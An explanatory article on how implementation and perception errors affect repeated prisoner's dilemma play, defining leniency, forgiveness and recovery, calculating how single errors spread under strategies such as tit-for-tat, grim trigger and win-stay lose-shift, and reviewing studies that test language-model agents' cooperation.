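# Noise, forgiveness and recovery from errors in repeated interactions among AI agents

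## Repeated games, errors and forgiveness

Two parties that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to each other's past conduct. For example, a customer may withhold payment from a supplier who shipped too little last month and keep buying from one who shipped in full. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose, has examined such dealings since the 1950s, mostly through a simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The field uses the word "noise" for errors in which an action goes wrong or the other side misreads it.

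The same problem arises when AI agents trade, divide up work or share resources over many rounds. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and acts through software tools. If an agent punishes every apparent breach, one accident can lead to lasting retaliation, but if it never punishes, others are more likely to exploit it. Testing how a model handles this requires the game, two notions of error, several standard strategies and three terms for what can happen after a defection.

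### The game and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners, each of whom does better by confessing, although both would do better if neither confessed than if both did.

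In the abstract version, each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The cells below give A's points first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the "sucker's" payoff, 0). These values are the most common in the literature, and all later calculations use them.

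If B cooperates, A earns 5 points by defecting (T) and 3 by cooperating (R). If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting (P) and 0 by cooperating (S). A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two players who each follow their own advantage end up with 1 point apiece, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S lead to this outcome. For the repeated game, theorists usually add a second condition, R > (T + S)/2. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, explains that this makes mutual cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

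### Why the ending matters

In a one-round game, nobody can respond to a defection, but in a repeated game the partner can. A player who defects against a partner who has been cooperating gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3), but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3) if the partner defects from then on. When partners retaliate like this, even a player who cares only about its own score can do better by cooperating if enough rounds remain.

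A known last round removes that condition. Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In round 9 both know this will happen whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. A commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for it to work, even if nobody knows exactly when the game will end.

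But the argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1982 work by David Kreps and colleagues in which a player merely suspects that the partner may be following a simple reciprocal rule. With that suspicion, the players can cooperate until close to the end in equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. So when a test announces that it will last ten rounds, a late defection is ambiguous. The model may be unforgiving, or it may have defected because the game was about to end.

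The usual remedy is a constant continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. Players never know whether the current round is the last, and the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an experiment with human players, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber set δ at 7/8, which gives eight rounds on average.

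Against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, steady cooperation does at least as well as defecting at once when δ is 1/2 or more. Steady cooperation yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once yields 5 now and 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ) after discounting.

A partner that only copies the player's last action is easier to exploit, because the player can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then defect again. This cycle yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²), which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. Axelrod's general condition for sustaining cooperation with this second partner is that δ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which are 1/2 and 2/3 here.

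Both thresholds assume a game without errors. Passing them makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two players who always defect have no reason to stop, however long they expect the game to last.

### Two kinds of error

In an **implementation error**, a player intends one action but a different one happens. For example, an agent decides to send its partner the data they agreed on, but the upload fails. Theorists also call this a "trembling hand", which *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) explains as a mistake that a player makes after deciding what to play. The term therefore does not cover an agent that decides to defect because it reasoned badly.

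In a **perception error**, a player acts as intended but the other player observes the action wrongly. For example, the supplier delivers everything, but a clerk misreads the delivery report and records half the crates as missing. Similarly, an AI agent might read a long log of its partner's work and miss the line confirming that the partner finished its share. Sometimes a player never sees the action and has to infer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Jonathan Bendor in which players infer their partner's move from their own payoff, and random variation in that payoff can mislead them.

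The two errors leave different records. After the failed delivery, both sides agree that nothing arrived, and only the intention is in doubt. After the misread report, the supplier has recorded a cooperation and the customer a defection, a situation that theorists study as private monitoring. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) explicitly make the simpler assumption that players make implementation errors but the history of moves is public.

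The error rate, ε, is the probability, per player and round, that an error flips an action or causes a misreading. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call it the noise level. At ε = 0.05, a ten-round, two-player game has twenty actions and an average of one error.

Models usually let errors run in both directions, so a player who means to defect sometimes cooperates by accident. This simplifies the mathematics but is not always realistic, since a van breakdown can prevent a delivery but cannot cause one. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation based on reputation, uses one-sided errors, so a player who wants to cooperate may fail for lack of resources, but every intended defection succeeds.

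Below, "defection" means the action itself, whatever the player intended. The partner usually cannot see the intention. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, for instance, the computer told players when it had changed their own move but never when it had changed the other player's.

### Seven strategies

A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's move after any history of play. The seven below recur throughout the literature on errors. The last column describes how a player using each strategy responds when a scripted partner (a fixed program) defects once and otherwise always cooperates.

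| Strategy | Rule | Response to the single defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | Goes on cooperating |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | None: it was defecting already |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last action | Defects once, then cooperates |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let each defection pass with a fixed probability | Cooperates with that probability; otherwise defects once, then cooperates |
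| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds | Goes on cooperating |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | Defects in every remaining round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last action after a payoff of 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 | Defects, and keeps defecting while the partner cooperates |

The last row looks odd, but it follows from the payoffs. A player using win-stay, lose-shift who cooperates and meets a defection earns 0, so it switches to defection. The scripted partner is cooperating again by then, so the defection earns 5 and the player repeats it. The player returns to cooperating only after a round in which both defect, because that round pays 1, which counts as a loss. How this strategy handles an error therefore depends heavily on its partner.

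Grim trigger has two versions. In Axelrod's definition, only the other player's defection triggers permanent defection, whereas in the definition used by Fudenberg and colleagues, a defection by either player does. The two versions lead to different play only when there are implementation errors, because a player following the rule never intentionally defects first. Under the second version, a player who defects by mistake must then keep defecting forever.

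A player using generous tit-for-tat must set the probability of forgiving a defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Per Molander, gives the highest probability that does not reward stingier players as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three on average. The entry itself prints 25 per cent for these payoffs, which does not follow from its formula. The player forgives at random so that a partner cannot predict which defections will go unpunished. A partner who knows that a player uses tit-for-two-tats, by contrast, can defect every second round without being punished.

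Five of the seven are **memory-one strategies**, each fully described by its probabilities of cooperating after the four possible outcomes of the last round. These outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). Unconditional cooperation is (1, 1, 1, 1) and unconditional defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). Of the other two, tit-for-two-tats depends on the last two rounds, and grim trigger depends on whether a defection has occurred in any earlier round.

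### Leniency, forgiveness and recovery

"Forgiving" has several meanings in everyday speech and in some of the literature. Yi and colleagues, for example, say that a player using generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection by not punishing it. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency from forgiveness. For them, a player is lenient when they give a partner the "benefit of the doubt" after a first defection, as many of their players reported doing, and forgiving when they are willing to return to cooperation after punishing the partner. Recovery differs from both because it is a property of the pair, not of either player.

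One ten-round game contains all three.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| B plays | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B first defects in round 3. A still cooperates in round 4, showing **leniency**, which means not retaliating after a partner's first defection. B defects again in round 4, and A retaliates in round 5. In round 6 A shows **forgiveness** by returning to cooperation after having retaliated, but B defects in retaliation for round 5. Both cooperate from round 7 onward, so **recovery**, the pair's return to lasting mutual cooperation, occurs in round 7.

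A has been playing tit-for-two-tats throughout, and B has been playing tit-for-tat with implementation errors in rounds 3 and 4. A cannot tell from the record that B's defections in those rounds were errors, because deliberate defections would have looked the same. Over the ten rounds, A scores 23 points and B scores 33. Each would have scored 30 if both had cooperated in every round.

Small changes to the sequence show how leniency, forgiveness and recovery differ. If B had cooperated in round 4, mutual cooperation would have resumed at once through A's leniency alone, and forgiveness would not have been needed because A had not punished B. If B had kept defecting from round 7, A's move in round 6 would still count as forgiveness, but there would have been no recovery. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it answers the first defection immediately and stops as soon as the partner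 cooperates. Fudenberg and colleagues' list of strategies includes a softened grim trigger that is lenient but not forgiving, since it waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection in them before it defects for ever. Plain grim trigger is neither lenient nor forgiving.

Generous tit-for-tat is harder to classify under this scheme. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that leniency requires a player to look back further than one round, and a player with a one-round memory cannot tell a first defection from a tenth. Generous tit-for-tat lets a third of all defections pass at random, so it is lenient towards a first defection only by chance. A tester who sees a model cooperate after one defection cannot tell whether the model is waiting for a second defection before it reacts, happened to let this one pass at random, or cooperates whatever its partner does.

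## Why a short game without errors cannot show recovery

Many tests of cooperation between language models use a short repeated prisoner's dilemma in which nothing goes wrong. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most of the games ran for ten rounds, a number stated in the prompt, and each model saw an accurate record of all earlier moves. The main result of such a test is a cooperation rate, the share of moves on which a model cooperated. A model can score 100 per cent and still be unable to recover from a single mistake, because no mistakes occur during the test.

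### Six strategies with one record

In the table below, each strategy plays ten rounds without errors against any of the six, including a copy of itself.

| Strategy | Moves in rounds 1–10 | Points | Chance of cooperating right after a partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 33% |
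| Tit-for-two-tats | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 100% |
| Grim trigger | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CCCCCCCCCC | 30 | 0% |

All 21 pairings of the six strategies give this record. Each strategy opens with cooperation and cooperates again after mutual cooperation, so they never reach a situation in which they would act differently. No move in the record depends on the last column, which is the one that matters for recovery. Of a memory-one strategy's four probabilities, this game uses only the probability of cooperating after CC.

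Fudenberg and colleagues call strategies that produce the same moves "observationally equivalent". Of the twenty strategies they compared with their players' moves, twelve cooperate with a copy of themselves in every round if there are no errors. They give this as a practical reason for adding errors, because pairs then go through more sequences of moves and their strategies are easier to tell apart.

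Language models can also cooperate so consistently that a short game doesn't show how they would respond to a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models that were current in 2025 play one ten-round game in each of the 15 possible pairings. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, all 300 moves were cooperative. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round, when no response was possible. Yet when the researchers asked the same models separately what they would do after a defection, their answers differed widely.

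A cooperation rate below 100 per cent is not much more informative. A model that cooperates in six rounds out of ten may have stopped for good after round 6, or it may have retaliated four times and resumed cooperating each time.

### The announced last round

Some tests do include a defection, but a ten-round game with a known end has a second problem. Suppose a scripted partner defects in round 5 and cooperates in the other nine rounds. A player using grim trigger finishes with 37 points, one using tit-for-tat with 29, and one that always cooperates with 27. Grim trigger looks unforgiving but earns the most, because the script cooperates after round 5 whatever the player does.

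*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), by Akata and colleagues, acknowledges that defecting can be optimal when a player knows the number of rounds and knows that its partner will always cooperate. In their ten-round games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, and a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes it on that basis as "a particularly unforgiving player". GPT-4 may have been unforgiving, but a purely selfish player who had worked out the partner's script would have made the same moves. A model cannot know in round 6 that its partner will go on cooperating, though by round 8 it has seen the partner ignore a defection.

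The ending also matters against a partner that does respond. Suppose both players are defecting, n rounds remain, and one considers offering cooperation. If the partner uses tit-for-tat, the player gets 0 points in the first round and 3 in each later round. If the partner always defects, the player gets 0 for two rounds before giving up, because it has to choose its second move before it sees whether the partner has responded. If the player keeps defecting, it gets 1 a round in both cases. Leaving aside the extra gain from defecting in the last round, the offer raises the player's expected score only if the probability of a tit-for-tat partner is more than 2/(2n − 1). That is 22 per cent with five rounds left and 67 per cent with two, and in the last round the offer cannot raise the score at all. So a player might try to repair a breakdown in round 4 but not in round 9, even if its opinion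 of its partner is the same.

Most of the five language models that Pal and colleagues tested apparently ignored the announced ending. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials of a single-round game, but both cooperated in the announced last round of a ten-round game, where the incentives are the same. Some newer models behave differently. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time at the end. The ambiguity of late defections is therefore a practical problem when a model like Gemini 3 Pro takes any test that announces its length.

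Affonso nevertheless calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens their play to grim trigger, because they hardly ever cooperated in the round after an opponent's defection (0.3 per cent of the time for Gemini 3 Flash). But tit-for-tat never cooperates in that round. The two strategies differ after the partner returns to cooperation, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting.

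### Scripting a defection

A scripted partner can supply the defection that an error-free game lacks. The next table shows each strategy's moves in rounds 6 to 10 against two scripted partners that otherwise always cooperate.

| Strategy | Partner defects in round 5 | Partner defects in rounds 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCC | CCCCC |
| Tit-for-tat | DCCCC | DDCCC |
| Generous tit-for-tat | DCCCC or CCCCC | C or D in rounds 6 and 7, then CCC |
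| Tit-for-two-tats | CCCCC | CDCCC |
| Grim trigger | DDDDD | DDDDD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DDDDD | DCCCC |

After a single defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are indistinguishable, and so are tit-for-two-tats and unconditional cooperation. A second defection, in round 6, separates the strategies in each pair. Both players defect in that round if one is using win-stay, lose-shift, and that player then switches back to cooperation.

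Generous tit-for-tat can still be identified only from repeated runs, because in any single run it can make the same moves as another strategy. With a one-in-three chance of forgiving each defection, it plays on average the same moves as tit-for-tat in four runs out of nine, as win-stay, lose-shift in two, as tit-for-two-tats in two and as unconditional cooperation in one.

Game length also limits these tests. If the defection comes in round 5, "permanent" retaliation lasts only five rounds, so a model that would have relented after six can't be distinguished from one that never would. Fudenberg and colleagues had this problem with games that averaged eight rounds. They say they had little power to detect degrees of forgiveness between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and that their estimated share of grim players may include some who would have punished for more than two rounds and then stopped.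 They rejected the continuation probability of 1/2 used in earlier experiments because many games would then last three rounds or fewer (seven in eight, by calculation), too few to show how far back a player looks.

A scripted opponent can also change its strategy permanently. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) switched the opponent's strategy mid-game and reports that models responded within a few rounds. Responding that quickly is useful when a partner's conduct really has changed, but it also makes a model retaliate against a mistake.

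A script of this kind cannot fully show recovery, because recovery depends on both players. The script returns to cooperation however the model treats it, whereas a real partner might have retaliated against the model's retaliation.

### Asking for the next move

Pal and colleagues used a less demanding method that doesn't require playing a game. They wrote a prompt that explains the payoffs, states what each side supposedly did in the previous round, and requests a one-letter answer. The two actions have the neutral labels L and R. They ran the prompt 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and asked for the opening move 50 times. They used the answers to estimate a complete memory-one strategy, including the responses that error-free play never reveals.

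The table shows the share of trials in which each model cooperated, with the model's own previous action written first. The last column is calculated from those shares, assuming that two copies of the model are cooperating, one defects by accident, no further errors occur, and both copies act only on the elicited shares.

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Mutual cooperation again within five rounds |
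|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 77% |

Four of the five models always defected after their partner defected. Yet the calculated chance that a pair recovers ranges from zero to 91 per cent across those four, so this response alone does not predict recovery.

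Pal and colleagues match Claude Sonnet 4's answers to a strategy known as Forgiver, which defects only after cooperating with a defector. If copy A defects by accident while copy B cooperates, A returns to cooperation in the next round and B retaliates. B has now defected against a cooperator, so B returns to cooperation while A retaliates, and the two continue to alternate indefinitely. GPT-5 does better partly because, in about half of cases, the copy that slipped defects again. This produces a round of mutual defection, after which both copies cooperate.

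### Why the elicited answers may not hold in play

That calculation assumes that a model looks back only one round and always responds to it in the same way. Pal and colleagues' data cast doubt on both assumptions. After defecting alone, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 trials when the prompt described only that round, but in none of 50 when the prompt also described a previous round of mutual cooperation. GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection in the one-round version. In the two-round version, it did so in 42 of 50 trials if it had defected first and in 16 of 50 if its partner had. If one of two GPT-5 copies defects first and both then defect, the chance that both cooperate in the next round therefore falls from certainty to about 27 per cent.

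The wording of the prompt also affects the result. After it alone had defected, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 49 of 50 trials, but it cooperated in none when the prompt added that the game would end with probability 1 per cent after each round. Announcing a continuation probability, the usual way to avoid end-of-game effects, can therefore change the responses being tested. And because the settings were chosen to make the model nearly deterministic, 50 trials mostly show that it answers one prompt consistently.

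A model can behave very differently in played games than its elicited strategy suggests. Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated, whereas in Pal and colleagues' trials it almost always did. The comparison is loose, because Affonso pooled ten different games, gave the full history and used a setting that allows more random variation. Still, it suggests that a model's elicited strategy may not hold under other conditions.

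Even a good estimate of both players' next moves does not show what happens in later rounds. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to newer models and recorded the next move of both sides. In some trials, the specified history showed one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro defecting while another cooperated. After apologising, the defector cooperated about 99 per cent of the time, but its partner did so only 46 per cent of the time. A test of recovery has to show whether the defector would keep cooperating if its partner defected, or whether the partner would cooperate a move later, but each trial ended before either could be observed.

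Pal and colleagues' ten-round games also cannot show whether models recover from a defection. No model defected before round 10, so the elicited answers about what follows a defection cannot be checked against actual play. A tester has to introduce a defection and then let both models play on.

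## How one error spreads, and which fixed rules stop it

If both players follow fixed rules, a tester can calculate how one error affects the rest of a game and compare a model's behavior with the result. For example, two players using generous tit-for-tat resume mutual cooperation an average of three rounds after an accident, while two players using plain tit-for-tat do so only with the help of another accident.

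All errors in this section are implementation errors, so both players see the move that actually happened. Both players use the same rule unless two are named.

### One accidental defection, round by round

Suppose A and B have been cooperating. In round 3 A means to cooperate, but an error turns the move into a defection. No further errors occur. Each cell shows A's move, then B's.

| Rule | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
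|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one possible run) | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | CC |

In the version of grim trigger used in the table, a defection by either player makes both defect permanently, so cooperation ends at once. In Axelrod's version, A cooperates once more in round 4, because B has not defected yet, and both defect from round 5.

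With tit-for-tat, A copies B's cooperation in round 4 while B copies A's defection. They swap roles in round 5 and again in round 6, so each alternates between 0 and 5 points and averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. From round 4 on, every defection copies the other player's previous one, so the retaliation never ends.

Players using generous tit-for-tat also take turns retaliating until one of them forgives a defection. In the run shown, B retaliates in round 4, A retaliates in round 5, and B forgives in round 6.

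Under win-stay, lose-shift, mutual cooperation always returns two rounds after the error. In round 3 A earns 5 and B earns 0, so A defects again in round 4 and B switches to defection. Both then earn 1, which counts as a loss, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5.

### Tit-for-tat loses a quarter of its score at any error rate

The alternation between two tit-for-tat players lasts until the next error, which is as likely to make things worse as better. If the error flips the move of the player who was about to defect, both cooperate and go on cooperating. If it flips the move of the player who was about to cooperate, both defect and go on copying each other's defection. The *Include noise* page in the documentation of Axelrod, a software library that runs tournaments between such strategies, shows an example of the second case. One flipped move starts an alternation in round 4, another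 leads to mutual defection in round 8, and the players are still defecting when the example ends.

The long-run average follows from how two tit-for-tat players copy each other. A's move in round 2 copies B's move in round 1, B's move in round 3 copies A's move in round 2, and so on. This chain of copies starts from B's first move, and a second chain starts from A's. Each round contains one move from each chain, and the chains never affect each other.

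Each move in a chain has a probability ε of coming out flipped. The probability that a given player cooperates in round n is then

c(n) = ½ × [1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ].

In round 1 this equals 1 − ε, because the player intends to cooperate and slips with probability ε. Each later round multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. For any error rate between 0 and one half, that factor is between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero and each player ends up cooperating half the time. Since the two chains are independent, each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD occurs in a quarter of the rounds. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

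*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) derives the same average, (R + S + T + P)/4, from the matrix of probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next.

With no errors, each agent in the pair earns 3 points a round, but with any positive error rate, its average eventually falls to 2.25. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, describes this as performance that "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". A lower error rate only delays the loss. At a 5 per cent error rate, the gap between the probability of cooperation and one half shrinks to less than a twentieth of its original size after 29 rounds. At 1 per cent, this takes 149 rounds.

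A short test misses most of the damage. In ten rounds with a 5 per cent error rate, two tit-for-tat players earn 27.4 points each on average, or 2.74 a round. A tester who saw only that figure might conclude that tit-for-tat copes fairly well with errors.

### How long grim trigger's cooperation lasts

Two players using grim trigger keep cooperating for n rounds only if none of their 2n actions goes wrong. If each action goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)²ⁿ. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of cooperating for ten rounds is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 82 per cent for ten rounds but only 13 per cent for a hundred.

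At a 5 per cent error rate, the first error comes after about ten rounds on average. From then on, both players intend to defect every round, and each earns an average of 1.15 points per round. The extra 0.15, above the 1 point each gets when both defect, comes from accidental cooperation, in which the player who slips loses 1 point and the other gains 4.

In a ten-round test at this error rate, about a third of grim pairs therefore cooperate in every round. Those games cannot be used to measure forgiveness, because they contain no errors to forgive.

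### How generous a player can afford to be

When two players both use generous tit-for-tat, each forgives a defection with probability q and otherwise retaliates. If A defects by accident and B retaliates, A faces the same choice one round later. The expected number of retaliations before one of them forgives is (1 − q)/q, which is 2 when q is one third and 9 when q is one tenth.

Each retaliation lowers the pair's total score by 1 point, because one player earns 5 and the other 0 when they could have earned 3 each. The original error also loses them a point, so when q is one third, an error lowers their total by 3 points on average. Mutual cooperation returns within five rounds in 87 per cent of cases. That is close to the 91 per cent calculated earlier for two copies of GPT-5 from its elicited answers, though the GPT-5 copies go through mutual defection before they cooperate again and lose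 more points.

The reasoning about chains of copies also applies when errors keep occurring. At an error rate of 5 per cent, each generous player cooperates 87.5 per cent of the time in the long run and earns 2.86 points a round.

A higher q would repair errors faster, but it would also make deliberate defection profitable. Two ways of cheating set the limit.

Suppose a partner defects once and then cooperates again. It earns T in the first round. In the next round it earns R if the generous player forgives and S if not. Over the two rounds it would have earned 2R by cooperating, so the cheat gains nothing as long as

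T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Suppose instead that the partner defects for ever. It earns T in the rounds in which the generous player forgives and P in the others. This is no better than steady cooperation as long as

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, which means q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three at these payoffs because the smaller of the two limits is the most generous safe value. That limit is the one that deters occasional cheating, since defecting for ever would be worthwhile only if q were above 1/2. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of the early literature, gives the same formula and value, 1/3, from work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992. Molander had already found that a player could add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation.

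The formula assumes a game that never ends. If another round follows only with probability δ, the cheat's punishment in the second round counts for less, and the first limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). At δ = 7/8, the value Fudenberg and colleagues used with human players, the limit drops from 33 to 24 per cent, which raises the expected number of retaliations after an error from 2 to 3.2. At δ = 2/3 the limit is zero, so no generosity is safe. A tester who compares a model with generous tit-for-tat in a short game should therefore lower the benchmark's generosity to suit the game's δ.

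### Why win-stay, lose-shift costs more per error

As Boerlijst and colleagues describe it, win-stay, lose-shift (called Pavlov in much of this literature) cooperates if and only if both players made the same move in the last round. Two players using it therefore always intend the same move, which is to cooperate after CC or DD and to defect after CD or DC.

The two players' moves differ only when an error flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε) in each round, where ε is the error rate. When ε is 5 per cent, the players therefore intend to punish each other in 9.5 per cent of rounds, and each averages 2.78 points a round.

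That is less than the 2.86 that generous players earn, even though win-stay, lose-shift repairs errors sooner on average and never fails to. The difference comes from the round of mutual defection, in which the pair loses 4 points. With the 1 point lost in the accident itself, each error loses the pair 5 points, against an average of 3 for generous tit-for-tat. The partner bears the whole loss, because the player whose move went wrong earns 5 and 1 over the two rounds instead of 3 and 3.

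### Contrite tit-for-tat

Under both rules, a player who defected by accident treats the partner's retaliation like any other defection. In 1986, Robert Sugden proposed a different rule, in which a player who defected without cause accepts the punishment that follows. Boerlijst and colleagues call this rule contrite tit-for-tat and define it using each player's "standing", which is either good or bad.

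- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects is in bad standing, unless the defection was a response to provocation. A player is provoked when it was in good standing in the previous round and its partner was not.
- A player using contrite tit-for-tat begins by cooperating, and defects only when provoked.

If A defects by accident in round 3, A is in bad standing and B is not. In round 4, B defects in response and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates and regains its own. Both are now in good standing, so they cooperate in round 5. Under plain tit-for-tat, A would have retaliated then for B's defection, but here it doesn't because that defection was justified.

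The exchange takes two rounds and lowers the pair's combined score by 2 points, one for the accident and one for the punishment. At an error rate of 5 per cent, contrite players average 2.90 points, more than either generous tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. A contrite player also loses only one round to a partner who always defects, while a generous player loses more.

Contrition requires more record-keeping because the same pair of moves can call for different responses. After a round in which B defected and A cooperated, A retaliates if B's defection was unprovoked and cooperates if it was deserved. To tell which, A has to work out each player's standing from earlier rounds. Both players also have to agree on what happened, because one misread move can restart the alternating defections.

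Boerlijst and colleagues also introduce a rule called Remorse, under which a player cooperates only if it was in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Two Remorse players recover too, but they first both defect for one round, and they resume cooperation one round later than contrite players.

### Recovery depends on the partner's rule

All the repairs so far involve two players using the same rule. Agents built on different models may well respond to errors differently, and then a rule that recovers quickly with a copy of itself can fail.

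| Pair | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat | Mutual cooperation returns after 5.5 rounds on average |
| Tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat | It returns in two rounds if the contrite player slipped; otherwise the two alternate until another error |
| Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift | A three-round cycle until another error |
| Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift | The same three-round cycle |
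| Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift | Mutual cooperation returns after ten rounds on average |

In the three-round cycle, the tit-for-tat player (plain or contrite) and its partner each cooperate once and defect twice. The outcomes repeat in the order CD, DD, DC, with the tit-for-tat player's move written first. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2 points. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated the long-run average for contrite tit-for-tat playing win-stay, lose-shift when errors are rare. With the same payoffs it is 2.33, although each rule scores close to 3 against a copy of itself.

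The second row of the table shows a limit of contrition. A contrite player repairs its own mistakes by accepting punishment, but it punishes its partner's mistakes like any other defection. If a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, its contrite partner punishes it, the tit-for-tat player responds with a new defection, and the two begin alternating defections. A generous player can end this alternation regardless of who made the mistake.

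*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which a rule's share of the population grows when it scores well. A generous version of tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, a contrite version was even more effective at restoring cooperation quickly. This is largely because players who have not adapted tend to answer a punishment with another defection, so someone has to let a defection go unpunished. Players who have adapted mostly correct their own mistakes, so generosity gives up points unnecessarily.

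Wu and Axelrod also concluded that win-stay, lose-shift "is not robust". The three-round cycle is one reason to believe them, because the rule needs a partner that will defect and then return to cooperation in the same rounds as it does.

### Looking back more than one round

Tit-for-two-tats stops a single error from spreading. If A defects by accident, B keeps cooperating, and the pair loses 1 point in total. With a 5 per cent error rate, two such players average 2.94 points a round, 0.01 less than two unconditional cooperators. But a partner who defects every second round earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

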